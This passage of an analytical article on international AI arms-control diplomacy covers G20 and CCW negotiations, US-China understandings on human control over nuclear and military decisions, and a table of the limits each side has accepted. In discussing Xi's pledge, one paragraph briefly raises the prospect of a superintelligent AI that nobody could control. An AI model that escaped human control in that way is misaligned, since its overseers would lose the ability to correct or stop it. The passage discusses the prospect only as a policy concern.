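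The G20 has one advantage over both Geneva and a majority treaty: it includes the United States, China and Russia, and almost no members whose consent is irrelevant. But its declarations are not legally binding, and it works by consensus, as the CCW does, so Burnham would face the same two objectors. The independent checks are probably the most valuable part, because nothing agreed so far includes any. The objectors would also find that part the easiest to turn into a promise to check themselves.

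### Which limits are on the table

| Limit | Who has accepted it | Form | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The United States and China, 2024 | Leaders' statement | None |
| People take part in military decisions, or in major operations | The United States and China, by the American account, 2026 | Unpublished understanding | None |
| Warnings about serious AI incidents | The United States and China, 2026 | Announced channel, details unsettled | None |
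| Rules on autonomous weapons | No agreed rules; CCW parties have agreed to draft an instrument by the end of 2028 | Mandate, legal status undecided | None |
| Limits on training, chips or what models can do | Nobody in these talks | Proposals from outside government | None |

The two strongest AI powers have accepted limits on who makes a decision, but not on the AI systems themselves. This partly supports the argument for use rules, which is that states will give up a particular use of AI more readily than AI itself. But in Geneva, Russia and the United States would not commit to binding use rules either. They have most consistently resisted being bound, and a treaty that restricts only uses would still bind them.

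The agreed limits are also shallow in Downs's sense, because they require little that the parties were not already doing. Neither country had announced a plan to let a computer start a nuclear war. The statements may still be useful, because an officer or engineer who thinks a project goes too far can now point to what a president has said. But these statements are weak evidence that the same governments would accept a rule that made them give up an advantage.

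Neither the United States nor China has publicly proposed a limit on its own training runs. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged both governments to signal that slowing the most advanced AI was at least a possibility, since companies and other key groups might not take the idea seriously until one of the governments did. Trump chose to keep things as they were.

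Xi's sentence about keeping AI always under human control is the closest either leader has come to a capability limit. Taken literally, it would forbid building an ASI that nobody could control, and nobody yet knows how to show that an ASI could be controlled. Xi has not said he means it that strictly, and Chinese companies are not acting as though he does. An American negotiator could still test this opening by asking what China would stop building if control could not be shown.

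Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could choose between Bessent's two versions of the understanding on military decisions and publish it in identical words, without either side giving up any chips or models.
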